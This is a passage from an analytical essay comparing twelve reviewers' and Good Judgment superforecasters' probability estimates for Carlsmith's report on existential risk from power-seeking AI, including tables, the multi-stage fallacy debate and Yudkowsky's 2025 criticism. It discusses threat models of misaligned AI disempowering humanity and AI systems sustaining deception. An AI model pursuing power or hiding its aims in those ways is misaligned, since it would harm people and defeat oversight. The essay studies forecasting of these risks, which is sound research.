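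Carlsmith looked for common causes in his own argument and suggested a very fast increase in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is, when APS systems arrive and how well society responds. He thought that even the intuitive argument has at least two separate parts, that AI arrives and that everyone then dies as a result, and that three parts was close to the minimum. However, he said he was considering revising his 40% for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had assumed.

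Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive. He still thought Carlsmith's estimates were far too low, partly because he considered survival more conjunctive than catastrophe.

### Where Lifland and Soares differ

Lifland and Soares both think some of the premises deserve very high probabilities, but for different reasons. Soares argues that the premises are correlated, so if the early ones come true, whatever caused them will probably make the later ones come true too. This could hold even if only one company could build APS systems. Lifland's argument relies on the number of actors, and is strongest when their failures are not closely correlated.

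The two biases would also need different remedies. Reducing Carlsmith's argument to a single question, such as whether power-seeking AI will disempower humanity by 2070, would remove the multiplication that worries Soares. Readers might still picture one system and forget the others, which is Lifland's complaint. Adding a reminder to each premise that many actors may be able to deploy APS systems would help with that problem, but would keep the six steps Soares objects to.

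Soares's alternative lists the steps needed for survival, so giving each step a middling probability could make the estimate of risk too high instead of too low. Lifland's alternative is to estimate directly, without a list of steps, how likely the world is to reach a stable state. The forecaster first has to decide how stable that state must be and how many actors it must restrain.

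## How the review compares with the others, and what they show about bias

Lifland's 30% is the third-highest of the twelve estimates Carlsmith has listed, after those of Soares and Kokotajlo. The median is about 3%, and seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's original 5%.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
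|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% (last three premises together) | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
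| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's numbers are for the three-step version of the argument. Carlsmith suspects that the second anonymous reviewer misread the last premise.

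The reviewers differ most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad puts alignment difficulty at 0.1% and the first anonymous reviewer puts it at 80%, while estimates for disempowerment range from below 1% to 95%. The reviewers differ much less on incentives. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5 to that gap, disempowerment 2.7 and timelines 2.2, while the other three premises together contribute about 2.6.

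A single low estimate can also make the total low. The first anonymous reviewer is more pessimistic than Lifland about both alignment and disempowerment, but expects developers to learn enough from small accidents to prevent large ones, and so puts the probability of high-impact failures at only 10%. If Lifland's 90% replaced that estimate, this reviewer's total would be about 20% instead of 2%.

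Some of the low estimates depend on slow timelines that now look wrong. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If every reviewer's timelines premise were set to 100% and nothing else changed, the median estimate would rise from about 3% to about 10%. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's estimates would still be roughly 1% and 2%, so slow timelines don't explain their optimism.

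### Why some reviewers gave low estimates

Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. His overall probability is ten times lower because he expected APS systems later, thought people would usually regain control, and doubted that losing it would be an existential catastrophe. He gave that last premise 50% because he thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might be better than human ones.

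In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he pictures society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep each other in check through competition. His examples are China and Amazon, which he considers powerful and not very well aligned with everyone else. He expects AI systems to check each other in the same way, because a misaligned APS system would appear in a world already full of other capable systems, including narrow ones that defend against hacking. Governments could also intercept chip shipments or bomb data centres to keep computing power away from it. He thinks a takeover would require either one system getting far ahead of the rest or many systems keeping up the same deception for years.

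Carlsmith answered with the example of chimpanzees. No single human has taken over the world, and humans compete with one another, but chimpanzees are still powerless. Misaligned AI systems could likewise hold each other in check while people become unable to compete. To keep competing, people would need aligned APS systems of their own or some other advantage, such as control of computing power, which Carlsmith regarded as a temporary fix if it worked at all. He also didn't think the systems would have to conspire, because if nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

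Lifland treats each additional developer as another chance of failure, while Aschenbrenner treats it as another potential defender. Correlation between developers' failures weakens both arguments, because each additional developer then adds less risk but is also less likely to be a reliable defender when others fail. Lifland puts a 90% probability on a costly failure and 80% on people never recovering from it, so he needs a reason that supports both. Carlsmith suggests one in his replies to Aschenbrenner: alignment methods may exist but work only on weaker systems, or cost so much that aligned systems can't compete.

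Garfinkel questions what kind of thing an APS system would be. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he notes that no individual human does "engineering" on the scale Carlsmith has in mind. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station. If a large network of separate AI parts takes over such work, human institutions may be a better comparison than human evolution or psychology. Problems might come from how the parts interact, and keeping people involved at certain points might help a lot. Garfinkel was generally more optimistic about a world where power-seeking emerges only from the whole network.

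Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He compared the network to Google, which is an agent in some sense but does not behave like a very big human. He still thought that much of the useful thinking would happen inside the individual parts, which developers would have to train by methods they don't fully understand. Developers could then face both sets of difficulties. Garfinkel said the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other section.

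The philosopher David Thorstad gave by far the lowest estimate, about one in five million. His review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he has since written a full critique of the idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
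- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's argument needs a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that neither the usual informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system might also have several goals and be unwilling to sacrifice the others for power.

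The usual reply is that a misaligned system would lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to overthrow anyone. The danger comes from systems that care far too little about whether they disempower people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. He finds no training failure that comes close to this. In one well-known case, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, but it was a very simple system. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

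Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't show how far a system would go to get it. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence. A system that understood morality without caring about it could give the same answer, and Thorstad himself says that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plans. His paper mainly shows that a claim is unproven, but the claim could still be likely. To defend 0.1% for alignment difficulty, he would need strong positive reasons to expect safe systems to be nearly as easy to build as dangerous ones. But even if he replaced his two most extreme numbers, for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, with Carlsmith's 40% for each, his total would be 0.7%, still well below Carlsmith's.

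### Products and direct estimates

Most reviewers did not estimate the total risk both directly and by multiplying their probabilities for the premises, so most of the reviews can't help to test Lifland's complaint about framing or check for the related multi-stage fallacy. Nine reviewers gave numbers for all six premises, and eight of those gave an overall figure within a percentage point of the product. Those figures don't show whether the same reviewers would have given a different answer to a single question about the total.

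Nanda, for example, gave every premise at least 50%, and his total is 9%. Someone who believes in the fallacy will think he chose safe, middling numbers, but the same numbers could come from a reviewer who is honestly uncertain about several separate things.

Three reviewers gave a figure that can be compared with the product of their probabilities. The last column shows how much the odds of catastrophe differ between the two figures.

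| Reviewer | Product of six premises | Comparison figure | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, his overall estimate | 2.4 |
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three steps | 1.5 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | about 2%, what he would have guessed | 5 |

All three comparison figures are higher than the products, as Lifland and Soares would predict. But two are poor tests, because the reviewers already believed in the bias. Kokotajlo said his real view was more pessimistic than his product partly because of the multi-stage fallacy, so his 65% includes a deliberate correction for it. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought even his 77% was a bit low, for the same reason.

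After Carlsmith published the reviews, Garfinkel commented that he was a little surprised by how small 0.4% was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that using so many steps had created "some amount of downward bias", even if the argument really does have that many parts. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this too and was thinking about how to address it.

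This is the best evidence of bias in the reviews, but it is one person's memory of a guess he never wrote down. The difference between his intuitive estimate and the product of his probabilities also doesn't show which was wrong, since his intuition may have been too high. And reviewers whose products matched their intuitions had no reason to mention it.

A bias of this size would still matter, since multiplying the odds in Carlsmith's original estimate by Garfinkel's factor of 5 would raise it from 5% to about 21%, most of the way to Lifland's 30%. But it would not bring the reviewers into agreement, because Garfinkel's estimate of a couple of percent is still about a fifteenth of Lifland's.

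AronT (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, agrees with Soares that people underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. The reviewers' answers show a correlation between two of the stages. Apart from Wallace, those who put alignment difficulty at 70% or more put disempowerment above 60%, and those who put alignment difficulty at 40% or less put disempowerment at 30% or less.

This correlation could be a sign of bias if the optimists about alignment did not become pessimistic enough about disempowerment once they had to assume that alignment is hard. But it would also appear if reviewers disagreed about something that affects both premises, such as how competently society deals with new technology, so it doesn't show that any one reviewer made a mistake.

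### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid for a larger test, a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith (2023) described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

The superforecasters, some of them AI experts, first answered a survey alone, much like the reviewers' form. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where participants could challenge each other and revise their forecasts, and reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round. The results below are medians of the last forecasts.

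| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 30% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, almost the same as Lifland's 44% and twice Carlsmith's 21%. They and Lifland therefore give similar chances that APS systems will be feasible, attractive to build and hard to align. Lifland thinks such a world would probably end in catastrophe by 2070, but the superforecasters expect people to prevent large accidents or recover from them. A tendency to choose middling numbers can't explain this difference, because the superforecasters put disempowerment at only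 5%.

A product of medians can differ from the median total without anybody being biased, so the gap between 0.2% and 1% doesn't necessarily show bias, though it resembles the one Garfinkel noticed and has the same factor of 5. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 80% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 80%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. The forecasters' own totals are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%.

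The difference can also go the other way. For the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, multiplying the median probabilities of the premises gives nearly 10%, but the median of the reviewers' own products is 3.5%. Several reviewers gave one premise a very low probability, but they chose different premises, so the medians leave out these low numbers while each reviewer's product includes them. Detecting bias among the superforecasters would require comparing each person's product with that person's direct estimate.

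Good Judgment's survey explained the worry about the multi-stage fallacy, then asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith quotes the question but does not report the answers. They would need to be read with some caution, because the question begins by telling forecasters that the method may produce low numbers.

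If the 1% was a direct estimate, it counts against the idea that the framing alone explains low numbers, because these forecasters could have ignored the product of their probabilities and written down 10% or 30%. The project's additional questions are a better test because they don't use the six premises. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% risk of such a catastrophe, even with 130 more years for it to happen. Working through Carlsmith's premises may have influenced their answers, but Samotsvety's forecasters had studied the report too, and they gave 38% to a similar question about catastrophe given AGI. So two groups with good forecasting records can disagree by a factor of six without multiplying any steps.

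The definitions caused some trouble here as well. One of the AI experts gave separate forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", a term Lifland also wanted clarified, and Carlsmith averaged them. The forecasts of 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are compatible because the thresholds differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that the difference justifies such a large gap.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the superforecasters. He had read some of their written arguments, which hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to trust their bare numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less established. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. He considered the last premise, to which they gave 40%, largely a question of ethics, on which skill at prediction gives little authority.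 Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their overall figure only from 1% to about 2.4%.

He accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him a little less worried, because higher ones would have made him more worried. If he had expected the lower numbers, the change should be only slight. He also recognised that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it, so their numbers could be more reliable than their written arguments suggest.

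Later results give some support to his caution about the superforecasters' record. In another project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. But underestimating AI progress doesn't explain Good Judgment's 1%, because its forecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive by 2070. Their low total comes from the last three premises, on which nobody has a track record.

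### Yudkowsky's criticism in 2025

The charge of bias came up again in 2025, in the LessWrong comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. The post suggests that people who seek inexpensive changes at AI companies have better incentives to think accurately than people who campaign for radical ones. Yudkowsky objected that moderates had believed things that now look absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he said "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

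Another commenter replied that this was false. Carlsmith's 80% is the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower category than agentic AI, and the premise requires more than somebody trying to build one. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter would have given the premise about 90%, leaving 10% mostly for the possibility that another kind of system would be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. But the commenter agreed that the report commits the multi-stage fallacy, because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

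The incentives premise is a poor target for Yudkowsky's criticism, because raising it from 80% to 100% would only increase Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to 6.4%. The commenter's point about other routes to a takeover is sounder, although Carlsmith had allowed a percentage point or two for routes outside the premises. To argue that 5% was far too low, the critics have to rely mainly on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where the reviewers disagree most.

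Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, repeated the accusation in December and called the fallacy "blatant". He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Carlsmith's report represented the views behind its funding decisions, and asked insiders for evidence to the contrary. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he had seen such reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth and let others examine the reasoning. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody can yet say whether the probabilities were bad, because the events they describe haven't happened.
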